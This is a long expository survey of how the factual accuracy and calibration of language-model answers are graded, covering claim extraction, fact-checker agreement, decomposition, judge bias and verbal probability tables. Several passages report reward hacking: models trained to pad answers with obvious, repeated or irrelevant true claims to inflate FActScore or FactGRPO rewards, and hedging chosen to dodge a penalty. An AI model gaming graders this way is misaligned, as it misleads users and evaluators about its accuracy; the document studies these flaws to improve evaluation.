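Metropolitansky and Larson tested the selection stage against human judgments of which sentences contained a verifiable claim. Three annotators, one of whom co-wrote the paper, labelled 6,490 sentences from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers. They began with two practice rounds of nine answers each and discussed their disagreements after each round. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.44 in the first round and 0.54 in the second. It reached 0.72 in the final round, in which two people independently labelled each sentence.

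Annotators also recorded whether they were confident. Both were confident about 82 percent of the sentences in the final round, and alpha for these was 0.86. Agreement on the remaining 18 percent must have been much lower to bring the overall figure down to 0.72. The increase from 0.44 shows that people can learn to apply the definition consistently, but three colleagues who have talked through their differences will agree more than strangers who have only the written guidelines. An author of the paper also settled the disagreements in the final round, so the "correct" label for a disputed sentence was the view of someone who had helped build Claimify.

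Claimify's classifications matched these labels for 91.8 percent of sentences. The labels probably favour it somewhat, but some of the differences from other systems are too large for that to explain. DnD and SAFE, which have no instructions for sentences without claims, extracted at least one claim from more than 90 percent of the sentences that people thought contained none. VeriScore, the scorer that Amatya and colleagues used to compare training methods, extracted nothing from about a third of the sentences that did contain a claim. All the systems ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may follow the instructions better. But with the same model and the same answers, the choice of extraction system had a large effect on which sentences a grader would check.

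### Missing context

Extraction can change the verdict on a claim by removing its context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles, in which the host's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations. An extraction system might reduce this to "John Smith supports government regulations." The claim looks complete, but a fact-checker might find that Smith opposes regulation of healthcare or AI and mark it false. That evidence doesn't contradict the original sentence, which was about his comments on one podcast.

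Other claims look incomplete but cause no trouble. "The court" in a sentence about halting the Florida recount and securing Bush's presidency can only be the US Supreme Court. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore don't rely on annotators to judge whether a claim contains enough context. They test whether adding context would change the verdict:

1. A language model writes a version of the claim with as much context as possible. For John Smith, this version mentions the podcast and its subject.
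2. The system searches for evidence on the short and the long version separately.
3. A language model decides whether the evidence supports each version, and the system compares the two verdicts.

With Google as the search engine, the two verdicts differed for 11.5 percent of Claimify's claims and for 11.9 to 13 percent of claims from the other three extraction systems. Some of these differences may come from the searches, since two queries can return different pages even when the missing context is harmless. Even so, the best system's rate of about one claim in nine is high enough to affect a comparison between two models with similar scores.

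A short claim and a longer version with more context can also get the same verdict even when the evidence for the short one is about something else. If a text describes someone called Miller as the architect of Trump's immigration policies, an extraction system might produce "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could then confirm the claim with a page about a John Miller who designs buildings. For nearly 8 percent of Claimify's claims, the evidence found for each version supported it, but the evidence for the short version didn't support the long one.

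### The dispute over human fact-checkers

Political scientists have argued for years about whether fact-checking journalists have too much discretion in choosing and interpreting statements. In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticised fact-checkers for treating a statement that contains several facts as a single fact, and for rating predictions of events that haven't happened yet. According to Ballotpedia's *Academic studies of political fact-checking*, Uscinski and Butler also objected that fact-checkers rate simplistic claims about causes as if evidence could settle them, and that a politician's average rating is misleading unless the statements were chosen neutrally. The last objection also applies to a model's average honesty score.

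In *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, Amazeen (2015) replied that Uscinski and Butler had relied on anecdotes from an unrepresentative sample. She compared verdicts by FactCheck.org, PolitiFact and the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker on the same claims in election advertisements from 2008 and 2012. The pair that agreed least did so 95 percent of the time, and alpha was 0.66. She took the agreement as evidence that the verdicts were accurate, because the organisations had reached them independently.

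Uscinski (2015) replied in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)* that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as easily. He also objected that the organisations had rated so few claims true that they would nearly always agree, whatever their reasoning. This is partly right, since two fact-checkers who each called 95 percent of claims deceptive at random would agree about 90 percent of the time. But alpha corrects for chance agreement, and 0.66 is far above chance, although it depends heavily on a small number of "true" ratings. No agreement statistic can rule out shared bias, because fact-checkers who make the same mistake also agree.

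Amazeen's comparison also doesn't show how fact-checkers choose claims, because it covers only those that at least two organisations had chosen to check. Lim (2018), in *Checking how fact-checkers check*, found that two organisations rarely check the same claim. According to Wikipedia's *Fact checking*, PolitiFact had published 1,178 relevant fact-checks and the *Post* 325, but only 77 statements appeared in both sets. The two gave 49 of these the same rating and another 22 a similar one. They agreed well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods, but much less on statements in the middle of the scale, such as those PolitiFact rates "Half True" or "Mostly False".

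An early version of Lim's paper attracted headlines by reporting that 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite ratings". The journalism institute Poynter (2017) showed that the scoring had produced this result. Lim had converted both organisations' ratings to five-point scales and then split each scale in two, so neighbouring ratings on either side of the split counted as opposites. Neither organisation had called a statement true that the other called false. Amazeen had also combined ratings, but by counting every degree of falsehood as the same verdict, which made agreement look higher.

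Later comparisons found that fact-checkers disagreed less about what was true than about what to check. Markowitz and colleagues looked at 513 of Donald Trump's statements as president that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse, and found 77.4 percent of them in the *Post*'s database of his false and misleading claims. That overlap is unusually high because the *Post* was trying to record every such claim. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact fact-checks, Snopes had covered 8 and FactCheck.org 21, and none of the verdicts conflicted.

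Markowitz and colleagues conclude that fact-checkers are remarkably consistent once they choose the same statement. Their main comparison can't fully establish this, since the *Post*'s database contained no statements it considered true. If the *Post* had checked a statement and disagreed with PolitiFact's negative verdict, the statement would have been missing from the database. The researchers could compare severity ratings for 109 statements, and the correlation was only 0.45. Allen and colleagues (2021) found more disagreement when three fact-checkers rated the same 207 articles. According to the conservative outlet The Washington Stand, the fact-checkers were unanimous on only 49.3 percent. But an article contains many claims, so they may have based their ratings on different parts of it.

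The largest of these comparisons covers Snopes and PolitiFact from 2016 to 2022. Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, used software to match 749 of Snopes's claims with similar ones at PolitiFact. The ratings were identical for 521, or 69.6 percent. The researchers then examined the other 228 by hand and sorted them by the reason for the difference:

| Reason for the difference | Claims |
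|---|---|
| The two sites use different rating scales | 98 |
| They focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes found the claim unproven, while PolitiFact reached a verdict | 13 |
| The verdicts conflicted | 1 |

Lee and colleagues therefore report only one real conflict in 749. This is good evidence that the two sites rarely disagree about the facts, but weaker evidence about whether two graders would give the same score. The 59 differences in focus are a matter of interpretation. For example, both sites knew that salaries in Congress had not risen since 2009. Snopes rated a claim about a 21 percent pay raise "False", while PolitiFact rated it "Mostly False" because lawmakers' office budgets had increased. That difference would affect the score in an honesty evaluation.

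The one conflict was also about interpretation. Ben Carson had written in a 2014 column that anyone caught taking part in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. When the two sites checked a claim about this proposal, Snopes took "anyone" to mean immigrants and rated the claim "Mostly True", while PolitiFact thought it could include any American and rated it "Mostly False". A grader of AI answers can avoid most disputes over which sentences to check by putting every sentence through the same procedure, but that wouldn't have settled this conflict, because both sites had chosen the same sentence.

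## How splitting a text into claims changes its score

Two graders can agree on which sentences to check, what those sentences mean, and which facts are true, but still split the sentences into different numbers of claims. Because the usual score divides by the number of claims, they can then give the same answer different scores.

### Precision and recall for long answers

Factual precision is P = S/T, for S supported claims out of T extracted. A model can raise its precision by saying very little, so evaluators often combine it with a measure of recall. They choose a number K of supported claims that a full answer should contain, and calculate

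R = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Supported claims beyond the first K don't raise recall.

Here are two lists that a grader might make from the bike-lane reply. They differ only in how the grader handles the statement about the council's report.

| Short list | Long list | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The lanes made cycling safer. | The lanes made cycling safer. | No |
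| The council's report says injuries fell by about 30 percent. | The council wrote a report. | Yes |
| | The report says injuries fell. | Yes |
| | The report puts the fall at about 30 percent. | Yes |
| Most residents support the lanes. | Most residents support the lanes. | No |
| Bike lanes made cycling safer in similar towns. | Bike lanes made cycling safer in similar towns. | No |

Precision is 1/4, or 0.25, for the short list and 3/6, or 0.5, for the long one. If K is 4, the short list has an F1@K of 0.25 and the long list 0.60. If K is 8, the figures are 0.17 and 0.43. The long list scores higher because it splits the one supported statement into three and leaves the unsupported ones whole. Splitting an unsupported statement into several unsupported ones would lower the score.

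### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

This way of scoring long answers goes back to *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). It scores individual pieces of information instead of sentences because the sentences in the biographies ChatGPT wrote contained 4.4 pieces on average, and 40 percent of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. A grader who marks whole sentences must either fail every mixed sentence or add a category for partial support, which people apply inconsistently.

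Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. A language model drafted a list of the claims in each biography, freelancers corrected the list, and other freelancers checked each claim against Wikipedia, at a cost of about $4 per biography. A system's FActScore is the average share of claims that Wikipedia supports in the biographies it attempted, so refusals don't count. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5.

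The definition rests on three assumptions, which *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, repeats:

- Nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim.
- Every claim is equally important.
- The source doesn't contradict or repeat itself.

Splitting matters so much because each claim is assumed to be equally important, so a statement that the grader divides into three counts three times. The first assumption also held only roughly. When the researchers examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, five were subjective and three were labelling mistakes. Wikipedia omitted another seven that it would probably have mentioned if they were true, but it didn't directly contradict them.

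The published scores also depend on how irrelevant claims were counted. The freelancers could label a claim irrelevant to the biography, and the percentages in the paper add up only if those claims stayed in T. Removing them would raise PerplexityAI's score from 71.5 to about 85 percent and ChatGPT's from 58.3 to about 65 percent, widening the gap between them from 13 points to roughly 21.

FActScore's extraction step suits only biographies. In 2024, Wei and colleagues published SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, for answers on any subject. It extracts claims, rewrites them to replace vague references such as "he", drops those that are irrelevant to the question, and checks the rest with Google. Song and colleagues objected that the relevance step also discarded many checkable claims. Their scorer, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims and uses the neighbouring sentences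 as context, which Amatya and colleagues explain makes the rewriting step unnecessary. But without a relevance step, a true but irrelevant claim counts in the model's favour.

Wei and colleagues reported F1@K, where K reflects the length of answer that people prefer. The choice of K has a large effect on scores. In *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 but 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but scored only 73.5 with K at 64 because it made fewer supported claims. Evaluators can also write prompts to suit the metric. *FactAlign* (2024) uses SAFE with K at 100, and each prompt asks for as many details and examples as possible. A model that answers briefly by default may do well on that test and still score badly on ordinary questions.

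### Seven ways to split the same biographies

Early evaluators paid little attention to how they split texts into claims. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this step on biographies that Min and colleagues had generated with 12 models, 500 from each. They split each biography in seven ways and checked every resulting claim with the same software. Six of the methods prompted a language model, with different instructions or examples. The seventh, PredPatt, split sentences by their grammar, and a language model then turned the fragments into full sentences.

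The results for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, both models from 2023 or earlier, were:

| Splitting method | Claims per GPT-4 biography | GPT-4 score (%) | ChatGPT score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the WiCE dataset | 36.2 | 54.8 | 51.4 |
| Prompt with a grammatical analysis | 48.6 | 53.3 | 50.7 |
| FActScore prompt | 57.9 | 55.9 | 52.2 |
| Prompt by Chen and colleagues | 58.2 | 56.1 | 52.1 |
| FActScore prompt, fewer examples | 59.2 | 54.9 | 52.2 |
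| PredPatt | 63.6 | 35.6 | 36.8 |
| Prompt based on Russell's logic | 77.7 | 51.1 | 48.2 |

GPT-4's score ranges from 35.6 to 56.1 depending on how the text is split, and under PredPatt it falls below ChatGPT's. But PredPatt splits text poorly. It produced claims such as "The bachelor possessed a master's degree", and the original sentences didn't support about 17 percent of the claims it extracted from GPT-4's biographies. Removing such claims raised both scores but left GPT-4 slightly behind, at 43.8 to ChatGPT's 45.1, so they don't fully explain why GPT-4 scored lower.

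Under the other six methods, GPT-4's score varies by only five points and always exceeds ChatGPT's. Five points is a fairer estimate of how much reasonable splitting methods differ, and a difference of that size can still change the ranking of models with similar scores. Alpaca 65B, for example, beat InstructGPT by 3.9 points under the prompt based on Russell's logic but lost by 0.4 under the WiCE prompt.

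Wanner and colleagues proposed DecompScore for choosing between methods of splitting a text. It is the average number of claims per text that the original sentences support, and higher is better. Their own method, based on Russell's logic, scored 42.3, against 20.0 for the WiCE prompt. The measure discourages invented claims and rewards thorough splitting. However, Huang (2025) points out in *DecMetrics* that a method could earn a very high score by repeatedly paraphrasing the same claim. Huang would test whether the claims together cover the whole text, whether the text supports each of them, and whether they avoid overlapping. These tests can expose a bad list, but several lists of different lengths could pass all three.

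### Why there is no smallest claim

The obvious remedy would be to split every text until no claim can be divided further. Wanner and colleagues tried this using the philosopher Bertrand Russell's idea that the simplest facts each concern one property of a thing or one relation between things. They split a set of example sentences by hand on this principle and gave them to a language model to imitate.

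One of their test sentences says when and where Alfred Hitchcock died, and that his suspenseful and thrilling films continue to captivate and inspire audiences and filmmakers. Some automatic methods found five claims in it. Using Russell's principle, the language model found eight and the researchers found 15. The researchers' list has separate claims for the month, day and year of his death, and four more for the films captivating audiences, captivating filmmakers, inspiring audiences and inspiring filmmakers.

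Suppose a model's biography of Hitchcock says he died on 29 April 1981, and only the year is wrong. If the grader counts the whole date as one claim, the model gets 0 out of 1. If the grader lists separately that he died, that it was in April, that it was on the 29th and that it was in 1981, the model gets 3 out of 4. Both lists represent the sentence accurately, but scoring the date as a whole suits a reader who wants to know when he died.

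Even the list of 15 claims stops at a point set by convention. When the researchers split an example about the astronaut Michael Collins by hand, they included the claim that he was born before he took part in the Apollo 11 mission. But they chose not to list claims that people and things exist, although a sentence about Hitchcock's death implies that he existed. Claimify requires the text to entail every listed claim, but that rule wouldn't settle where to stop, because any sentence entails endlessly many weaker claims.

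### Restoring the context

A system can restore the context that splitting removes, but if it adds more than a missing name, the checker judges a larger claim than the original. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a system that turns "He was a director", which is true of Tarantino, into the false claim "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director".

Different ways of combining splitting with added context gave different average scores on the same 12 sets of biographies. Splitting the text and checking each claim by itself gave an average of 33.0 percent. Rewriting each claim with context after the split raised it to 46.0 percent. The highest average, 61.5 percent, came from adding context to each sentence first, then splitting it, and showing the checker both the claim and the full sentence. In this last way of checking, called DnDScore, the checker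 judges only the small claim and uses the context to help identify what the claim is about.

Repetition could explain some of the increase, because a name or profession added to every sentence can become a new true claim each time. Filtering out duplicates removed nearly half of the claims from the highest-scoring version but lowered its score only to 59.2. The filter missed some duplicates, though, and in a biography of Dr. Dre it kept several claims that all meant he was a rapper.

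Many of the low scores probably came from claims in which the checker couldn't tell who or what was meant. In one comparison, adding context changed 16 percent of all verdicts from false to true and only 3 percent from true to false, and about half of the changes to true involved replacing a pronoun. But the added context can be wrong. One system added another wrestler's name to a claim about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, and the checker then rejected the true statement that he had begun his wrestling career. Steps taken after the model has finished writing can alone produce a 28-point difference in scores, though these averages all come from automatic verdicts and so don't show which procedure is most accurate.

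### Padding

If every claim counts equally, a model can improve its score by adding statements that nobody would dispute. The short list for the bike-lane reply has one supported claim out of four. Suppose the reply had also included "The town has a council", "The town has residents", "Some of the residents own bikes" and eight more sentences like them. Precision would rise from 0.25 to 12/15, or 0.8, although the user would have learned nothing more about safety. F1@K doesn't prevent this, because the added claims count towards recall too. With K at 4, F1@K would rise from 0.25 to 0.89.

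Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, found that obvious or repeated statements can raise a text's score on real scorers. They trained models to write biographies made up of obvious statements, or of the same safe facts in different words. Under FActScore, ordinary biographies by the model Mistral 7B scored 54.0 percent, while its biographies full of obvious statements scored 83.0 and its repetitive ones 78.0. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, reached 82.2 percent with obvious statements. When the researchers put false statements into ordinary biographies and added enough padding, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

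Their remedy, CORE, selects claims between the splitting and the checking:

1. The grader lists statements that are true of almost any subject of the same kind, such as "this person exists" or "this person breathes".
2. A model estimates the probability p of each extracted claim, given those statements. The claim's weight is −log p, so a claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of only 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 has a weight of 3.
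3. The software chooses the set of claims with the largest total weight, on the condition that no claim in the set entails another. It also requires the original text to entail a minimum share of them.

The condition in the third step rules out repetition, because paraphrases entail each other. The weights favour specific claims over vague ones. In practice, the software also subtracts a small amount from every weight to drop claims that are nearly certain in advance.

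CORE would give both bike-lane lists a precision of 0.25 if its models judged every pair of claims correctly. The claim that the report puts the fall at about 30 percent entails that the council wrote a report and that the report says injuries fell, so CORE would keep only that claim of the three. It would also drop "The town has a council", which follows from the existence of a council report.

In the experiments, CORE lowered GPT-2's score for obvious biographies from 82.2 to 0.7 percent, while Mistral's ordinary biographies lost only about four points. Mistral's ordinary answers to medical questions lost more, falling from 83.4 to 71.3 percent. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that CORE can't stop every form of manipulation and that it depends on the models that judge entailment and probability. The grader must also decide which statements are too obvious to count. "The town has a council"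 is padding in an answer about bike lanes but could be the main claim in an answer about local government.

Padding can raise a text's score even when it contains no claims. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested software that scores how well a summary matches its source. Adding stock phrases such as "the document discusses" raised the scores from several specialised programs by 0.1 to 0.15 on average, about as much as correcting a factual error did. One program's score for a sentence about the release of the PlayStation 4 rose from 0.33 to 0.76 when the researchers added a sentence saying that the summary matched the document. Padding hardly affected the scores from GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose language model prompted to do the same task, but the model sometimes relied on facts from its training instead of the source. When the source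 contradicted well-known facts, it rated an unsupported summary above a supported one in about 3 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent otherwise.

Models also pad their answers without being asked. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of the long answers from every model version that wrote them. Such claims raised a model's reward under a training method called FactGRPO, because the reward depended mostly on S/(1 + T). In one training run, the model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It said that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers plan gardens and take the climate and soil into account. The factual part of its reward was 0.93 out of 1.

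### The 2026 reproduction study

The comparison of five training methods by Amatya and colleagues, published in October 2026, is the most thorough test of how these choices add up. The researchers applied every method to the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested the results on biographies, on general requests for factual information (a set called Alpaca-Fact) and on two sets of short questions. Besides repeating the extraction, switching to Wikipedia as evidence and leaving out responses with no claims, they tried three other changes to the grading of the same answers:

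| Change in the grading | Effect |
|---|---|
| Use a different K | F1@K moves by more than 0.1 |
| Remove irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Use a different model judge for short answers | Up to a third of the labels on TruthfulQA change |

For comparison, among the versions that answered at length, training never changed precision by more than seven points on biographies or four on Alpaca-Fact.

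K had such an influence partly because the researchers set it to the median number of claims per response among the models they were comparing, so adding a model could change the other models' scores. On biographies, the untrained model's F1@K was 0.442 with K at 5 and 0.331 with K at 29. The order of the methods barely changed, but whether their gains were statistically significant depended more on K. After irrelevant claims were removed, FactGRPO had one small significant gain. When the researchers added a second FactGRPO run to the comparison, K for biographies rose from 20 to 23 and the gain was no longer significant.

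FAITH, which had taught the model to answer in a word or two, was the method whose precision rose from 0.101 to 0.781 when responses without claims were excluded. These figures imply that only about 13 percent of its Alpaca-Fact responses contained any claim, so the higher precision describes roughly 32 of 248 responses. On biographies, the same model had the highest precision of all, 0.374, but it averaged only 0.6 claims per response and its F1@K was only about 0.04. F1@K was designed for cases like this, and it works as intended here.

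Amatya and colleagues found that precision fell by about twenty points when Wikipedia articles replaced web search, whereas *FactAlign* reports that replacing Google with Wikipedia had very little effect. The results probably differ because FactAlign's scorer could search all of Wikipedia, while Amatya and colleagues allowed only the article about the person in question. That article supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. The narrower source also made two methods look better than the untrained model, though they had looked worse with web search. Neither source is clearly better, since a short article leaves out many true things about a person, and a web search can find support on unreliable pages or on pages about someone else with the same name.

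Some of the variation is noise. When the researchers evaluated the same model twice with SAFE, on 64 prompts, its score differed by 1.5 points, and the margin of error was wide enough to include FactAlign's first measured improvement of 2.7 points. Scoring the trained and untrained models together, on 190 prompts, gave nearly the same improvement with a much smaller margin of error. An improvement of that size can therefore be real, but comparing scores from separate sessions can't establish it.

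Changing the judge changed the scores for short answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether models repeat common misconceptions, the untrained model's accuracy was 41.6 percent when GPT-4o was the judge and 46.6 percent when the judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open model. With either judge, the model scored much worse after training with FactGRPO or FAITH.

The two researchers who went through 300 claims by hand also checked VeriScore's automatic verdicts. They worked independently, without seeing its labels. They agreed with each other on whether the web evidence supported a claim in 78 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.50. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84 percent of the time. Its mistakes were mostly rejections of claims the researchers considered supported. They confirmed 97 percent of its acceptances but only 65 percent of its rejections.

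If those rates held for all the biography claims, the untrained model's precision would be about 0.57 (0.351 × 0.97 + 0.649 × 0.35), not 0.35. This estimate is rough because the audit sampled equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones, and the rates exclude claims on which the two people disagreed. The relevance filter was also too strict. The humans agreed with 99 percent of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55 percent of its decisions to remove one, so the true effect of irrelevant claims is probably smaller than the table suggests.

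The study's limits affect its conclusion about training more than its findings about grading. The researchers trained each method only once, on one small model with 8 billion parameters, and used only English questions. They also retrained FLAME on a model with 70 billion parameters, following its original design, and it beat ordinary training by 2.6 points on biographies, about half of the published gain of 5.6. Larger models and longer training might produce bigger improvements, but two extraction runs could still produce different lists of claims, and graders would still have to decide whether an empty response should count as zero.

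## How sure the answer sounded

Factual precision penalizes a false claim equally whether the answer hedged it or stated it flatly. A calibration score reflects the difference, but it requires a probability for every claim. Prose usually has only a word such as "probably" or "might", and often not even that, so the grader has to turn the wording into a number.

### Kent's odds table

Intelligence analysts ran into the same difficulty in March 1951, when a US intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the official and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked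 the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80 percent.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, responded with a table:

| Phrase | Chance | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

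They had started with 11 phrases and tried to assign odds to each, but decided that the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and that readers wouldn't notice them. Kent accepted "likely" and "we believe" as synonyms for "probable". He wanted analysts to use "possible" only when they couldn't estimate the odds, and never to strengthen it with words like "serious".

Some colleagues laughed at the table, and others objected that it gave language a false precision. According to the introduction to a later reprint of Kent's essay, his efforts "did not prevail". Wark surveyed intelligence readers in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found that they generally agreed on what "probable" meant but disagreed a lot about other phrases.

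Even a word as easy to interpret as "probably" leaves the grader of the bike-lane reply a wide choice of probabilities. The reply's "Probably, yes" was false, so its Brier score is 0.36 if the grader reads "probably" as 0.6, and 0.81 if the grader reads it as 0.9. Kent's range for "probable", 63 to 87 percent, gives scores from 0.40 to 0.76.

### How readers interpret hedges

Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what probability the authors meant by words such as "likely". Each person gave a minimum, a best estimate and a maximum. The official US range for "likely" is 55 to 80 percent. When people saw only the words, their ranges overlapped the official ones by 32 percent on average. (By this measure, a range of 1 to 15 percent overlaps one of 5 to 20 percent by 10 points out of a combined 19, or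 53 percent.)

Participants' best estimates for "likely" averaged 73 percent, with a standard deviation of 13 points. Their estimates for "unlikely" averaged 29 percent, with a standard deviation of 21 points, so they disagreed more about "unlikely". These figures include participants who had access to the official ranges.

How people interpret a word like "likely" also depends on the subject. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, members of the public took "likely" to mean anything from below 10 percent to 100 percent. Of 19 professional avalanche forecasters, 10 put it at 50 percent or less, and one took "triggering is likely" to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Forecasters may choose such low numbers because even a 10 percent chance of setting off an avalanche seems high to them.

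How sure an answer sounds may also depend on the language. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked seven to ten native speakers of each of seven languages for lower and upper bounds on the confidence that hedged answers expressed. The English speakers' ranges were 23 points wide on average, so even one reader doesn't have a single number in mind. Japanese speakers gave lower figures than English speakers for the most confident phrases, and Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures for the least confident ones. But a language model wrote the phrases separately in each language, so some of the difference may come from the phrases rather than the readers.

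### Human ratings and model judges

A grader can ask the model to state its confidence, have people or a judge model rate the wording, or look up each hedge in a fixed table. Human ratings are the most direct evidence of how sure an answer sounds, but researchers have to decide what to do when raters disagree.

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected 50,000 ratings of 10,000 hedged answers, which language models had written at five intended levels of confidence. For each level, the researchers averaged the ratings from people who had reliably followed the instructions, then discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from that average. This left 12,762 ratings, and only 1,622 answers still had the required three ratings. The screening removed careless work, but it must also have removed ratings from careful people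 who interpreted a phrase unusually. The remaining ratings therefore show more agreement than ordinary readers would.

Model judges are cheaper than human raters, but their ratings depend on the prompt. When Tao, Yeh and colleagues compared GPT-5-mini's ratings with the average human ratings, the model's typical error was 14 points out of 100 with one prompt and 20 with another.

A judge's own knowledge can also affect how it interprets a hedge. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave 94 people and ten models sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how likely the speaker thought the event was. Nobody could know whether these statements were true, so people and models had only the wording to go on. Seven of the models matched the typical human answer better than the average individual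 did. When the statements were about general knowledge instead, the six best models rated the same hedges 7 points lower on average when the statement was false than when it was true, and for "possible" the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller difference.

In a calibration test, this bias would make the model under evaluation look better than it is. A judge will tend to underrate how confident a claim sounded if it recognises the claim as false and overrate it if it recognises the claim as true, and both mistakes improve the model's Brier score.

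Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, used a Llama 4 model to rate the hedging in answers from 80 models. They tested the Llama model on sentences that combined 30 names, 13 hedges and 20 everyday statements, such as "their boss owns a blue car". It rated stronger hedges higher, and the researchers concluded that it was reliable.

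The right order doesn't guarantee the right numbers. One judge could take "probable" to mean 0.6 and another 0.9, and both could pass. The test also couldn't reveal the bias that Belem and colleagues had found, because the judge couldn't know whether the statements were true. But in the main study, the judge rated answers to exam questions, and the same Llama model got 79 percent of those questions right when it took the exam itself. Tao, Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the judge only on a small scale.

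The judge's instructions also contained scored examples, which partly determined its scale. An answer with "I think" got 0.8, and one that began "I'm not really sure about this, but I think" got 0.6. An answer that named two possible episodes of a television series got 0.5, even though it contained no hedging words. Another researcher could reasonably have ranked these answers differently.

### A distribution for each hedge

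An average can hide a split among readers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 expressions of probability and compared the results with averages from 20 older studies of people. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 percent and people at about 37. But few people put it near 37, since one group puts it near zero and another near 50.

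*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, May 2026) replaces the single number with a distribution over how confident a phrase might sound to different readers. It uses the Beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β. The mean is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β means closer agreement among readers. For each hedge, a language model wrote 20 uncheckable sentences based on templates such as "The neighbour is home." Three small models rated each sentence three times, and the researchers fitted a distribution to the scores, up to 180 per hedge.

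When the same three models rated the answers collected by Tao, Yeh and colleagues, their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the human averages. This is good evidence for the models' means but not for their spreads, because three models may not disagree the way human readers do. Terranova and colleagues fitted Beta distributions to ranges given by people, which is a sounder basis, although they had at most ten people per language. Neither approach can represent the split over "possible", because a Beta distribution can't have one peak near zero and another near 50.

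Using a distribution changes the Brier score less than one might expect. The expected score is

(mean − outcome)² + variance

Suppose readers take "probably" to mean 0.75 on average, and the claim is false. If they disagree widely (α = 3, β = 1), the variance is 0.0375 and the score is 0.60. If they mostly agree (α = 15, β = 5), the score is 0.57. Moving the mean from 0.6 to 0.9 changes the score far more, so the grader's main decision is still which mean to use.

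Yeh and colleagues also propose a measure, Faithfulness Divergence, that penalises a confident false answer more heavily when readers agree that it sounded confident. A model could therefore reduce the penalty by choosing phrases that people interpret inconsistently. The researchers intend the measure for diagnosis and advise against using it alone as a training target.

### How a fixed table changes the verdict

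A fixed table is transparent, and every grader who uses it will convert a hedge in the same way. But institutions have published different tables. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* lists the ranges that NATO, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) use for "likely". Suppose a model gives 100 answers, each marked "likely", and 75 are true. If the grader uses the midpoint of each range, the results are:

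| Source of the table | Range for "likely" | Midpoint | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence | 55–80% | 67.5% | Underconfident by 7.5 points |
| NATO | 60–90% | 75% | Perfectly calibrated |
| EFSA | 66–90% | 78% | Overconfident by 3 points |
| IPCC | 66–100% | 83% | Overconfident by 8 points |

The average Brier score varies only from 0.188 to 0.194 across the four tables, because most of it comes from the 25 false answers. Whether the model is judged overconfident therefore depends more on the choice of table than its Brier score does. The grader could instead accept any accuracy within the range. The model would then pass under all four tables, but so would one whose "likely" answers were true only 66 percent of the time.

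A table that assigns values to expressions of uncertainty is more likely to reflect what readers understand if it is based on research. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) uses a table from a meta-analysis of 35 common expressions, but that table still gives "likely" the same value whether the subject is an avalanche or a train.

### How far a hedge reaches

Grammatically, the "probably" in the bike-lane reply applies only to the answer about safety. But a reader might apply it to all the later sentences too, since they are meant to support that answer.

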